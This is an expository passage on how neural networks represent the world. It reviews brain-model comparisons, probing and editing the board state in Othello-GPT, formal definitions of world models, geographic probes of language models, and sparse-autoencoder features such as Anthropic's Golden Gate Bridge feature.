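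Networks can also score above chance without training. In *Large Language Models as Modal Models in Linguistics*, Suzuki and Sugawara (2026) discuss a study in which untrained networks predicted a non-trivial part of people's brain responses to sentences. A later analysis of the same data attributed much of the networks' predictive success to simple variables such as sentence length and word position. Suzuki and Sugawara conclude that it is too early to say language models meet 3M++, partly because neuroscientists have no agreed sequence of language areas to compare with a network's layers.

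The visual areas of the brain have an order, and training affects whether a network's layers reproduce it. *Diverse task-driven modeling of macaque V4 reveals functional specialization towards semantic tasks* found that V4 usually matched a higher layer than V1 did in trained networks. Both areas matched the same layer in an untrained network of the same design, and also in networks trained on a few tasks, such as solving jigsaws. Reproducing the order is therefore better evidence of a correspondence than a score above chance, because the architecture alone does not produce that order.

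*Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision* (Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues, 2022) made the broadest attack. Its main target was Brain-Score, a set of benchmarks that rates networks on how well they predict neural responses and behaviour in monkeys and humans. Schrimpf and colleagues (2020) had proposed testing models against all the available experimental results and improving the most accurate ones. Bowers and colleagues objected that this method discards the most useful information. For example, one experiment used in Brain-Score compared photographs with line drawings, among other conditions, to find out whether networks rely on shape. Brain-Score averaged the results over all the conditions, so a network could score well overall even if it did badly on the drawings.

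They also argued that good predictions do not show that two systems work the same way. A digital clock has no gears, yet it perfectly predicts the position of the hands on a mechanical clock. This example is less damaging to the work on monkeys than it first seems, because Yamins and colleagues compared intermediate stages as well as outputs, which for clocks would mean comparing the gears with the circuits.

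The problem of confounded images is harder to solve. Suppose every face in a set of images is both round and pink, and nothing else is round or pink. A network unit that responds to pink would predict the responses of a neuron that responds to round shapes, even on new images from the same set. This is the same problem as ink in photographs of moles. An experimenter can solve it by changing one feature at a time, for instance by showing a round grey face.

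Such experiments often find differences between networks and people. *Severe testing of deep learning models of cognition (ii)* (2026) describes one in which an object's parts stay the same but their relation changes, so that the part that was above is now below. People classify the altered object differently, but the network does not. Earlier comparisons, however, found that networks trained for accuracy made errors largely like those of people and monkeys. Both findings can be true, since a network can make similar mistakes on ordinary photographs and still ignore a relation that those photographs seldom test.

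Accuracy may also be a worse guide to resemblance than it was in 2014. *Fixing the problems of deep neural networks will require better training data* (2023) agrees with Bowers and colleagues that networks often match human accuracy using strategies unlike those of humans, and reports that this problem is getting worse as networks become larger and more accurate. It recommends changing how researchers train networks rather than abandoning the networks.

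Defenders of Brain-Score replied in *Let's move forward* (2023) that Bowers and colleagues had not offered an alternative model, and that the Brain-Score community was adding new comparisons with humans. Golan and co-authors (2023) accepted that large sets of natural images may not distinguish between mechanisms, and wanted models tested on everything from natural images to controlled experiments. They still argued that networks are better than theories stated only in words, because a network makes a definite prediction from an actual image.

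In response, Bowers and his co-authors denied that they wanted to abandon networks. They rejected the requirement that every serious model of vision be able to process images, and insisted that models should aim to explain rather than predict. The two sides mostly disagree about what should count in a model's favor. A psychological theory that explains why people notice a swapped relation may be unable to identify any photographs, and such a theory can earn no credit on Brain-Score.

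### Stricter maps and tests in both directions

If linear maps let too many networks score well, one remedy is to restrict the maps. Thobani, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues tested this idea in *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms* (2025) by looking for the strictest maps that still accurately predict one animal's neural responses from another's. The paper develops 3M++, and its co-authors include Cao and Yamins, both proponents of that account.

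A good map should find that the same area is similar across animals and that different areas are dissimilar. The team measured this with

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

where a is the average dissimilarity between recordings from the same area in different animals, and b is the average dissimilarity to other areas. If a is 0.2 and b is 0.8, s is 0.75. Suppose a stricter map raises these to 0.7 and 0.9. The other areas now look more different, but so does the same area in another animal, and s falls to about 0.22.

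Similarly, in the real data, a strict method called soft matching, which pairs individual units, predicted other animals' neural responses poorly and was also worse at telling brain areas apart. In recordings from 31 mice, the best maps were linear maps with a correction for the non-linear step that neurons apply to their inputs. In human brain scans, ordinary linear maps did about as well as any, perhaps because scans are too coarse to show the effect of that step.

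Testing in both directions helped more than making the test stricter. Suppose network A has one unit, which responds to faces, and network B has the same unit plus another that responds to something the brain doesn't respond to. Both networks predict a face-sensitive neuron's activity perfectly. But that activity predicts all of network A and only one of network B's two units, so only the test from brain to network reveals the extra unit.

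The team applied this to networks trained under a spatial constraint on their units, similar to the one that gives the visual cortex its layout. Linear maps from network to brain barely distinguished these networks from others, but maps from brain to network separated them clearly. The brain-to-network maps favoured networks with a moderate spatial constraint, as earlier studies had on other grounds.

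This weakens the complaint that linear maps cannot tell models apart, but the new test has a limitation. Electrodes record only a small sample of neurons, so the recordings may fail to predict a model unit even when the brain has a counterpart to it. The team acknowledges that this could affect the results.

The scores also bear more directly on the first half of 3M than on the second. They show that variables and neurons respond alike to images, but the second half requires matching causal relations, and neither Yamins and colleagues nor Thobani and colleagues changed the activity of any neurons to measure the effects downstream. Tests in both directions also don't solve the problem of confounded images. If every face is round and pink, a unit that responds to pink and a neuron that responds to round shapes predict each other perfectly, and telling them apart requires an image that separates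 colour from shape, such as a grey face.

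## The board state inside a network trained on Othello

The recordings from monkeys sampled a few hundred sites in brains that nobody fully understands. In the board game Othello, by contrast, anyone can work out the complete state of the board from the list of moves. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, used this to test whether a network trained only on lists of moves would come to represent the board. As of 2026, their network, Othello-GPT, is old and tiny, with about 25 million parameters, but researchers still use it to test ideas about what networks represent.

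### Predicting legal moves

Two players, Black and White, take turns placing discs of their own colour on an 8-by-8 board, which starts with four discs in the centre. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own, and every trapped disc then changes colour. For example, if a line contains an empty square, two white discs and a black disc, in that order, Black can play on the empty square and turn both white discs black. A player who cannot trap any discs misses a turn.

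Othello-GPT is a *transformer*, the design behind most language models. It computes activations at each position in a sequence from that position and the earlier ones. Its input is a list of squares, such as A4 and H6, in the order they were played. The network is not given the facts that A4 is next to B4, that there are two players or that discs change colour. Li and colleagues trained it to predict the next move in 20 million games of random legal moves.

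On new games, the trained network's first choice was illegal 0.01 percent of the time, compared with 93.29 percent before training. A second network, trained on about 140,000 championship games, made illegal choices 5.17 percent of the time. To check whether the first network had succeeded by memorizing games, the team trained another without any game that opened on C5, one of the four possible first moves. Its error rate was still 0.02 percent.

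### Reading and editing the board

The team then trained probes to read each square as black, white or empty from the 512 activations at the latest move. They tried linear probes and probes with two layers. The lowest error rates across the network's eight layers were:

| Probe | Untrained network | Trained on championship games | Trained on random games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 26.7% | 23.6% | 20.4% |
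| Two-layer | 25.4% | 9.4% | 1.7% |

Always guessing "empty" would be wrong about 47 percent of the time. The probes had a lower error rate than this even on an untrained network, because some information about the moves survives random processing. Training the network made little difference to the linear probes' accuracy but a large difference to that of the two-layer probes.

However, a two-layer probe can do some computing of its own, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cautions that the probe, rather than the network, may have computed the board. The same kind of probe recovered little from the untrained network's activations, which partly answers this concern. But the trained network might still have contained intermediate results that the probe completed.

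*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) compares the discovery of a board state inside the network to finding two kinds of seeds laid out in a grid that matches an Othello game in progress. One would suppose that whatever has been calling out legal moves uses the seeds to keep track of the board. An obvious test is to move a seed and check whether the next call fits the new arrangement.

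Li and colleagues did the equivalent. They chose a board B′ that differed from the real one on a single square, and changed the activations x in small steps until the probe read B′:

x′ = x − α ∂L(p(x), B′)/∂x

Here p(x) is the probe's reading, L is the loss when the correct answer is B′, and α is the step size. This is the usual training procedure, except that it adjusts activations instead of weights. Later layers partly undid an edit made at one layer because they also used information the edit had not changed. The team therefore repeated the edit at every layer from the fourth to the last.

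If the edit changes the disc in the row above from black to white, Black's move to the empty square should no longer be legal, unless another line allows it. If N moves are legal on the edited board, they should be the network's top N predictions. An illegal move among the top N counts as two errors, since it also displaces a legal one. Across 1,000 positions, the network averaged 2.68 errors without the edit and 0.12 with it, or roughly one misplaced move in every 17 positions.

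In another 1,000 cases, no legal game could produce the edited board, and the average number of errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06. This is the most persuasive result in the study, because a network that had only stored typical games would have had no basis for its predictions.

### "Mine" and "yours"

Because the linear probes failed, Li and colleagues concluded that the network represented the board in an essentially nonlinear way. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, showed that a closely related representation was linear. They replaced the labels black, white and empty with mine, yours and empty, where "mine" means belonging to the player whose turn it is. In their tests, linear probes reached about 75 percent accuracy with the black and white labels and 99.6 percent with mine and yours.

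The two sets of labels describe the same board, so it may seem odd that the choice matters. Let m be 1 if a disc is mine and −1 if it is yours, and let p be 1 on Black's turn and −1 on White's. The disc's colour, with 1 for black and −1 for white, is then

c = m × p

Suppose the activations contain m and p, each of which is either 1 or −1. A linear probe can compute only a weighted sum plus a constant, am + bp + k. A disc is black when m and p are equal and white when they differ. The probe's scores for the two black cases add up to 2k, and so do its scores for the two white cases. If the probe scored every black disc above zero and every white disc below zero, 2k would have to be both positive and negative. No linear probe can therefore recover the colour from m and p, although a two-layer probe can.

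Linear directions also made editing easier. Nanda and colleagues turned one of the opponent's discs into the player's own by adding the probe's "mine" direction for that square to the activations at every layer. The average number of errors fell from 2.72 to 0.10, slightly better than the earlier method. They also erased discs by adding the "empty" direction, which left an average of 0.02 errors.

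The mapping from activations to board already existed, but the first team missed it because of the terms they used to describe the board. Nanda and colleagues describe this as the danger of projecting our preconceptions onto a network. A failed probe is therefore weak evidence that a network doesn't represent something, because the researcher may have chosen the wrong variables. The same difficulty arises with the Forth Rail Bridge, whose structure depends on whether one takes its parts to be the beams or the points where they meet.

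Nanda and colleagues also imagine a network that computes gravitational forces and has a neuron whose value is the square of the distance between two objects. We could correctly call this a nonlinear representation of distance or a linear representation of distance squared, which is the quantity in Newton's law. Whether a representation is linear depends partly on which quantities we treat as basic.

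### A definition of a world model

Researchers often say that Othello-GPT has a "world model", but they use the phrase in several ways. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, propose a formal definition. They apply it to other examples, but it fits Othello-GPT well:

| Symbol | Meaning | In Othello-GPT |
|---|---|---|
| W | the world | a game in progress |
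| α | the observation function, from world to data | writing down the moves |
| X | the input data | the list of moves |
| f₁ | the first part of the network | the layers up to the probe |
| Z | the activations | 512 numbers for each position |
| f₂ | the rest of the network | the remaining layers |
| Y | the output | a score for each possible next move |
| M | a simplified state of the world | each square as mine, yours or empty |
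| φ₁ | the function from world to simplified state | looking at the board |
| g | the function from activations to simplified state | the probe |

There are two routes from a game to a description of its board. One is to look at the board directly. The other is to write down the moves, run the network's first layers on them, and apply the probe. The activations contain a world model if both routes always lead to the same description:

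φ₁ = g ∘ f₁ ∘ α

The symbol ∘ means that the function on its right is applied first. If we draw the spaces as points and the functions as arrows between them, the equation means that the diagram *commutes*.

The equation alone is too easy to satisfy. For any network, someone could choose an arbitrary function g, compute its output, and define φ₁ as the function that gives the same result. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg therefore require both φ₁ and g to come from classes of simple functions chosen in advance. Linear functions are a common choice for g, while φ₁ might be any function that a person can readily describe. This requirement makes the definition *nontrivial*, along with further conditions that exclude cases in which the data or the task already supplies the model.

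A world model is *learned* if no function as simple as g can read M from the raw input. Part of Othello-GPT's board fails this condition. A square outside the centre is empty exactly when it has not yet appeared in the list of moves, which a linear function can check. Disc ownership is different, because whether a disc has changed sides depends on combinations of moves.

To measure how much the network adds, Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, trained predictors on simple facts about the moves, such as who placed a disc on each square and how long ago, without working out which discs had flipped. They got about 80 percent of squares right. A linear probe for black and white got only 74 percent, so its accuracy doesn't show that the network represents anything beyond those simple facts. The probe for mine and yours closed 92 percent of the gap between the simple predictors and perfect accuracy.

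A world model is *emergent* if no comparably simple function can compute M from the output. In Othello, many different boards allow the same legal moves, so a list of legal moves does not determine the board. The clusters in the last hidden layer of Esteva's skin classifier would not be emergent, because that network already outputs a probability for each disease.

Finally, a world model is *causal* if it determines some aspect of what the network outputs:

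h ∘ f₂ = φ₂ ∘ g

For Othello, φ₂ takes a board and returns the legal moves, while h picks out the moves the network scores highest. The interventions tested this equation by changing the board that g reads and checking whether the top moves changed as the rules require. If M determines the entire output, the model is *causally complete*. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg expect this to be rare outside simple artificial tasks. Causal abstraction, a more general theory of matching interventions, raises further problems.

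### A lookup table

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg argue that a system can behave accurately without having a world model. They point out that a program could predict every board in tic-tac-toe by looking up the moves so far in a stored list. There are fewer than a million possible sequences of moves, so the program would be easy to write.

Whether the table satisfies the basic equation depends on how it works. If it has one switch for each sequence of moves and turns on the one that matches, a linear function can read the board from the switches, because the function's weights for each switch can store the right board. The table still has no learned world model. Marks in tic-tac-toe never change, so a linear function could read the board from the moves themselves. The model is also not emergent, because the program's output is a board.

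An imaginary table that has one switch per Othello game and outputs the legal moves is harder to exclude. No simple function can compute the board from the moves or from the output, so the table meets both of those conditions. It also satisfies the causal equation as long as exactly one switch is on.

If the network had one switch per game, adding the probe's direction for "C4 is mine" would partly turn on every switch whose board has my disc on C4. The output would blend the legal moves from many unrelated games, when it should be the legal moves on the edited board. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg recommend testing causality with activations that no real input produces, and Othello-GPT passed such a test on boards that no legal game can reach. It also has far too few activations for a switch per game.

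### A homomorphism with restricted maps

This account is based on shared structure, since Li, Viégas and Wattenberg describe a world model as a kind of homomorphic image of the process that generates the data. Many games lead to the same board, so φ₁ maps them all to one state, much as the coarser board put two houses on one square. The limits on φ₁ and g address the objection that structural matches are too easy to find. The observation function also helps because it links the network to the game, whereas nothing similar links three siblings to the three houses whose order they happen to share.

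The definition preserves less than a homomorphism usually does, because it covers only states of the board and leaves out how a move turns one board into the next. In *From States to Dynamics*, Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) found that the total probability Othello-GPT gives to illegal moves rises as the game goes on and reaches 7.1 percent at move 58. This is compatible with the 0.01 percent error rate, which counts only the network's first choice.

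Cao and colleagues also found that linear probes could distinguish legal moves from illegal ones, and illegal moves onto occupied squares from illegal moves that trap no pieces. They did no interventions, so it remains open whether the network uses this information.

A strict equation, like structural accounts, has trouble with misrepresentation. If the probe reads one square wrongly in one game, the equation is false and the network counts as having no world model. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg allow the equation to hold approximately, which lets us say that the network usually represents the board correctly and sometimes gets a square wrong, although the wrong reading might instead come from an error in the probe.

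The definition also doesn't mention the network's users, so it fits Duede's functional sense of representation better than his relational one. Drawing conclusions about a game from the activations still requires rules for interpreting them, which *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) calls "bridge principles". These include the convention that assigns each input item to a square on the board.

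### Many local rules

There is good evidence that Othello-GPT works out the current board using a large collection of local rules. It can't update the board after every move, as a person following the game does, because a game can last 60 moves and the network has only eight layers.

*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) describes a neuron, found in earlier work, that follows a rule about particular squares. If the last move was A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, the neuron shifts the network's representation of B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs". A general procedure for flipping discs would not need a rule for particular squares.

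To look for such rules systematically, Singh and colleagues fitted a decision tree to each neuron. A decision tree predicts a number from a short series of tests, such as whether C4 is empty. In the sixth of the eight layers, the trees explained more than 70 percent of the variance for 913 of 2,048 neurons. They then switched off the neurons that, according to their trees, respond to a particular pattern that makes a move legal. The move's probability fell by 0.057 on average when that pattern made it legal, compared with 0.031 when a different pattern did. The rules therefore have the predicted effect, but other mechanisms must produce a good part of the network's behaviour.

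The network doesn't always seem to need the whole board to predict legal moves. Nanda and colleagues found that from about move 30, it sometimes settled on the correct legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where the probe first read the whole board correctly. Simpler cues may be enough late in a game, when most empty squares are legal moves. But the network still seems to use the board alongside these cues, since editing its board representation in the second half of games changed the predictions as expected, with 0.11 errors on average instead of 1.99.

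If "world model" means a compact set of general rules, these findings are strong evidence against Othello-GPT having one. They are much weaker evidence against the claim that it represents the board. The definition requires that a simple function can read the board from the activations and that later layers use it, regardless of how the earlier layers computed it. Many of the local rules also refer to squares as mine, yours or empty, so stating them presupposes the mapping.

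The objection matters more for what a user can infer. Someone who knows that a program contains the rules of Othello can trust it in any position, but a collection of local rules may have gaps. The paper that presents the formal definition accepts that a network can combine a world model with fragile shortcuts, in which case the world model explains only part of its behaviour. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) reports that networks trained on Othello do not rely on the board when they learn new tasks.

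This network may use local rules more than networks in general do. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues found that Leela Chess Zero, a strong chess program, represents the best future moves, and that in some positions its choice of the current move depends on these representations.

### Other networks and other rules

Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models of different designs on the same games. When trained on all the random games, every model had an error rate below 0.1 percent. The rate rose to between 2.8 and 6.2 percent when the models had to produce two moves in a row, far more than independent errors at the earlier rate would explain.

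Yuan and Søgaard worried that the earlier results might depend on probes, so they compared the models' representations with one another and found them very similar. They regard this as stronger evidence than probing. The comparison avoids having to choose whether a probe should label discs "black" or "mine". But similar training could give several networks the same structure whether or not it represented the board, so probes and interventions are still the more direct evidence.

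Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026), in *MetaOthello*, changed the rules of Othello. In one variant, only the two outermost trapped discs change colour, and in another, trapped discs disappear. They trained single networks on a mix of standard Othello and a variant, and linear probes could read the board in each game. A probe trained on one game could edit the board in the other almost as effectively as that game's own probe.

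A third variant kept the rules but scrambled the names of the squares. The probe directions for the two versions looked unrelated at first, with an average similarity of 0.03, where 1 means identical. A single rotation of each layer's activation space raised the similarity to 0.98. Such a flexible rotation can also make random directions more similar, but only up to about 0.68. The network had apparently learned one structure for both versions, as an account based on shared structure would predict, since the names of the objects should not matter.

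### An easy target

These results are among the clearest evidence that a network's internal variables stand for parts of a target, but Othello is an unusually convenient target. The board has 64 squares with three states each, and a short program can compute the correct state from the moves without noise. Garg could therefore set the highest possible score for a probe at exactly 100 percent, whereas the neuroscientists had to estimate theirs from other monkeys. The rules also give the correct answer for every edited board, including boards that could never occur in a game.

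The training data were also convenient, because a computer could generate 20 million games of random play, which covers the game much more widely than human play does. The network trained on championship games had to learn the same rules, but its best two-layer probe got 9.4 percent of squares wrong. Its data were scarcer and reflected strategy, so it is hard to say which of these led to the higher error.

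Most targets have no short program that can serve as φ₁. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg give the example of a network trained to predict the next character in Amazon reviews. One of its neurons tracked whether the review was positive or negative, and fixing that neuron's value changed the tone of the text the network generated. Here φ₁ is a reader's judgement of the review. If the neuron's value doesn't match the reader's judgement of a sarcastic review, either could be wrong, and we can't check by replaying the moves, as we can in Othello.

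## How language models represent places

Unlike Othello-GPT, language models learn from text about a world that no short program can reproduce. Places are a convenient part of that world to study because their coordinates are undisputed. They also make it easier to distinguish structural correspondence from reference. A network's activations for European cities could form a map of Europe even if none of them referred to a city, and a single variable could refer to Paris without being part of a map.

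### Reading coordinates from names

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, tried to extract a map of the world from Llama-2, a family of language models that is now several generations old. They collected the names of 39,585 cities, lakes, buildings and other places, keeping only those whose Wikipedia articles had at least 5,000 views in three years. A language model splits text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a list of activations for each token at every layer. Gurnee and Tegmark ran each name through the model, saved the activations at its last token, and fitted a linear probe by choosing the weights W that minimize

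‖Y − AW‖² + λ‖W‖²

Each row of A holds the activations for one name, and the same row of Y holds the place's latitude and longitude. The second term penalizes large weights, which makes it harder for the probe to memorize its training examples. They scored the probe on places left out of the fit:

R² = 1 − (the probe's squared error) / (the squared error of always guessing the average)

The score was 0.88 for the smallest model (7 billion parameters) and 0.91 for the largest (70 billion). A similar probe of the largest model scored 0.86 for places in the United States but only 0.36 for places in New York City, most of which are obscure.

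A nonlinear probe did only slightly better on the world map (0.93 for the largest model). Asking for the place's coordinates in the input made almost no difference, but putting ten random tokens before the name lowered accuracy more than Gurnee and Tegmark expected. They also trained probes without one kind of place, such as natural landmarks, and tested them on that kind. They measured error here as the share of places whose predicted positions are closer to the tested place's true location than its own predicted position is. Guessing gives 0.5. The error rose only from 0.11 to 0.15, so cities and landmarks seem to share one system of coordinates.

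Gurnee and Tegmark themselves raised the most serious objection. Suppose the activations contain only an on-off variable for each country. A probe could then give Norway a weight of 62, Kenya a weight of 1 and Chile a weight of −35, and predict roughly the right latitude for every place in those countries. The probe would have learned where the countries are from its training labels, and the network would represent only which country each place is in.

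Gurnee and Tegmark therefore left out one country at a time when training the probe. With the largest model, the error for places in the missing country rose from 0.07 to 0.16, which is still far better than guessing. The probe tended to put a missing country in the right direction from the others but in the wrong absolute position. Gurnee and Tegmark called this weak evidence that the network contains a map of its own, because the network might instead have variables for regions larger than countries.

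### A rough map from words alone

The network might also have learned only which words go together. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, tested this by running the same kind of probe on *static word embeddings*, which give each word one fixed vector that summarizes which words tend to appear near it. The vector for a place name is the average of the vectors for its words, so word order makes no difference and no network processes the name. Barenholtz also used embeddings with one vector per Wikipedia article, which distinguish Paris in France from Paris in Texas. The results below, which include Pythia, another family of language models, are for 5,984 places not used to fit the probe.

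| Source of the vectors | R² (latitude / longitude) | Correlation within countries (latitude / longitude) | Median error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, average of the words in the name | 0.48 / 0.55 | 0.07 / 0.05 | 3,480 km |
| Wikipedia2Vec, average of the words in the name | 0.61 / 0.66 | 0.13 / 0.09 | 2,879 km |
| Wikipedia2Vec, vector for the article | 0.79 / 0.79 | 0.25 / 0.11 | 2,448 km |
| Pythia, 2.8 billion parameters | 0.77 / 0.81 | 0.21 / 0.13 | 1,192 km |
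| Llama-2, 7 billion parameters | 0.89 / 0.90 | 0.36 / 0.24 | 758 km |

Word statistics alone give a rough map of where places are. Barenholtz found that the names of eastern places have vectors closer to those of British spellings such as "learnt", while western places are closer to "ucla" and "purdue", and southern ones to "dengue". Many of these words correlate with latitude or longitude, although none of them states a coordinate.

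The article vectors match Pythia on R², but Pythia's median error is less than half as large. R² depends on squared errors, so a few places predicted to be on the wrong continent can outweigh many small improvements. The article vectors have an advantage because each is already linked to the right place, whereas a language model has to identify the place from its name. They also come from Wikipedia, the source of the place names.

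A predictor that uses only each place's country, and outputs the average position of that country's places, reaches an R² of 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude, which is better than Llama-2. Barenholtz concludes that Llama-2's advantage over word vectors comes mostly from putting places in the right country.

However, another of Barenholtz's results shows that Llama-2 does contain some geography within countries, most of which simple word vectors lack. Barenholtz removed from Llama-2's activations everything that a linear function could predict from the country, then trained a new probe on what remained. The new probe could no longer locate places in the world, but the correlation within countries rose from 0.35 to 0.55 for latitude and from 0.23 to 0.53 for longitude. Removing what the word vectors could also supply lowered these correlations only to 0.46 and 0.39. The original probe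 presumably made little use of this information because getting the country right reduces the error much more.

### Why text contains a map

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, explain how word statistics can produce a map. They assume that how often two place names appear together depends on the distance between the places:

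P(i, j) = P(i) P(j) C(d(i, j))

P(i) and P(j) are the frequencies of the two names, P(i, j) is how often they occur close together in text, d(i, j) is the distance between the places, and C is some function of distance. If C were always 1, the names would occur close together only as often as expected by chance.

Suppose three towns, a, b and c, lie a mile apart along a straight road, and the following table records how strongly each pair of names is associated:

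| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| b | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| c | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 |

Common embedding methods in effect break such a table into its *eigenvectors*, lists of numbers that multiplying by the table only rescales. One of them here is (1, 0, −1), because multiplying the table by it gives (0.75, 0, −0.75). An embedding that includes this pattern gives the towns values in proportion to 1, 0 and −1, which match their order and spacing along the road, even though the method never receives their positions.

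For the 48 contiguous US states, Karkada and colleagues calculated the patterns that would result if the association between two states depended only on the distance between their centres. The broadest patterns agreed well with those in word embeddings and in the activations of a language model. The team also studied the months of the year. When they deleted every pairing of two month names from their statistics, the months still formed a circle in the right order, because words such as "ski" and "beach" go with particular seasons. They expect geographic structure to survive similar deletions for the same reason.

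On this theory, an embedding consists of waves that vary slowly or quickly across the map, and a linear probe approximates latitude by adding waves together. The sum can follow a straight line in the region where the probe was trained and bend away from it elsewhere. This could explain why every probe, including the one on Llama-2, did worse than guessing the average position when Barenholtz left a whole continent out of the training data. The result shows that these probes do not extend to new regions, but the activations could still have a map-like shape.

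The co-occurrence results undermine the inference that if a probe is accurate, the network has a model of the world. Li and colleagues do not count structure already present in the data as part of a "learned" world model, and they gave the geography probes as a case that needs more work. But places appear together in text partly because they are near each other, so a network that learned only these word statistics would still have learned something that depends on geography.

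The statistics do not make a representation refer to a real place. In 2012 Max Louwerse and Nick Benesh showed that the text of *The Lord of the Rings* encodes the spatial structure of Middle-earth. A probe trained on such statistics could predict where the Shire lies on Tolkien's map, although the Shire does not exist. The map of France and the map of Middle-earth could come from the same process and have the same kind of structure, so something else must make the map of France about a real place.

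### The Golden Gate Bridge feature

Reference is easier to examine in a single variable that seems to stand for one thing. Individual neurons seldom do, perhaps because a layer has fewer neurons than the network has things to keep track of. A *sparse autoencoder* is a second, smaller network that researchers train to find clearer variables in a layer's activations x. It computes a long list of *features* and then tries to rebuild x from them:

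fᵢ = max(0, eᵢ · x + bᵢ)

x̂ = c + Σ fᵢ dᵢ

Here fᵢ is the activity of feature i, eᵢ is the direction in which the autoencoder reads the feature, and dᵢ is the direction, of length 1, that the feature contributes to the rebuilt activations x̂. The constants bᵢ and c are also learned. Training minimizes

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction. The second penalizes activity, so that only a few features are active for any one token.

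In 2024, Adly Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic trained autoencoders with up to 34 million features on a middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, one of the company's language models. One feature was active on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages. It was also active on photographs of the bridge, although the team had trained the autoencoders only on text.

Researchers usually label a feature by looking at the inputs on which it is most active. The label "Golden Gate Bridge" is therefore mainly a claim about correlation: the feature is strongly active on inputs about the bridge. This doesn't establish what weak activity means or how later layers use the feature. To test its effect on later layers, researchers at Anthropic fixed the feature at ten times its normal maximum. When asked about its physical form, the model then replied that it was the Golden Gate Bridge. Anthropic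 let the public try a similar version for a day, and the model brought up the bridge in answers about unrelated subjects.

This effect fits the label, but ten times the maximum is far outside the network's normal operation. A variable for the *phrase* "Golden Gate Bridge" and the words that usually accompany it might have a similar effect.

It is also unclear how much the feature reflects the network and how much it reflects the autoencoder. Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders on the same activations from a Llama model, changing only the random starting point. The autoencoders had about 131,000 features each but shared only about 30 percent of them. Patrick Leask and colleagues (2025) found that a second autoencoder could break the first one's features into parts. For example, a feature for Einstein split into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person".

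An autoencoder might create a feature for a landmark even when the network has no separate variable for it. Suppose a network records a structure's type (bridge, tower or museum) and its city (San Francisco, London or Paris) along six perpendicular directions of length 1. An autoencoder with six features can reconstruct the activations for any structure by activating two of them. An autoencoder with nine features can use a single feature for each combination, such as "bridge in San Francisco". The reconstruction is equally good, but the total activity falls from 2 to √2, or about 1.41, so training favours the nine features. Amplifying the "bridge in San Francisco" feature would strengthen both "bridge" and "San Francisco", so the intervention would seem to confirm the feature's label.

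Choosing features is therefore partly like choosing whether to divide the Forth Rail Bridge into beams or joints. Several ways of dividing up the activations may support true claims about the network, and a feature can be useful without being the only right unit.

### Information and use

A geographer who takes a probe's output as a claim about Paris supplies both denotation and a key, so under DEKI the output represents Paris regardless of what the activations were doing beforehand. What the activations represent when nobody is reading them is a separate question. In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, Harding (2023) proposes three conditions for a language model's activations to represent a property: the activations must carry information about the property, the model must use that information to perform a task, and the activations must be capable of misrepresenting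 the property.

The map and the bridge feature both meet the first condition, but it is easy to meet. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) gives the example of tree rings, which carry information about a tree's age without involving any cognitive system. Most place names determine a location, so any layer that preserves the name also preserves information about the coordinates. The condition also does not distinguish a feature for the bridge from a feature for the phrase, because the two nearly always occur together in text.

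There is less evidence of use for the map than for the bridge. Gurnee and Tegmark looked for single neurons whose weights aligned with their probes. One neuron tracked the release dates of songs, films and books, and fixing it at different values changed the decade that the model predicted for a work. For places, they only switched neurons off and looked for the passages where prediction worsened most. With one neuron off, these were mostly about tropical climates, and in the worst case the loss rose by 2.1, which divides the probability of the correct token by about eight. The neuron clearly affects prediction in such passages, but it may track tropical climate rather than latitude. Gurnee and Tegmark did not move a city on the internal map to see whether answers about its neighbours or time zone changed to match.

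Intervening on the bridge feature did produce the kind of output that its label predicts. This meets the use condition better, though a very large artificial change may not show how the model uses the feature at ordinary levels.

### Whether distances do any work

Someone travelling with a map relies on the distances between its dots as well as on which city each dot represents. Artiga describes a test for whether a system relies on such relations in *Understanding Structural Representations*. If a closer match between the relations in the system and those in the world makes success more likely, we have evidence that the system uses the match.

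Artiga applies the test to a cell in a cricket's hearing organ that is on when there is ultrasound from a bat and off otherwise. Someone could map the difference between the cell's two firing rates onto a difference between two sounds, but the cricket's escape depends on the individual states, not on the relation between them. If the "on" rate doubled and still occurred only with ultrasound, the cricket would escape just as often.

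A language model could treat cities in the same way. If it answers "Which country is Lyon in?" from a stored fact about Lyon, we could rearrange the vectors for all the cities, adjust the later layers to suit, and get equally good answers. If it answers "Is Lyon closer to Geneva or Warsaw?" by comparing positions, then distorting the distances should cause mistakes. We cannot determine from a probe's accuracy whether the model uses stored facts or compares positions.

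Mallory argues in *Formats of representation in large language models* that transformers at least have an operation that can use such relations. An *attention head* is the component that moves information from one token to another. It calculates a vector q for one token and a vector k for the other, and takes their dot product, q · k, which is large when the vectors point in similar directions. This allows relations between activations to affect later steps. Mallory contrasts transformers with recurrent networks, an older design that compresses text into a single hidden state and has no operation for comparing embeddings.

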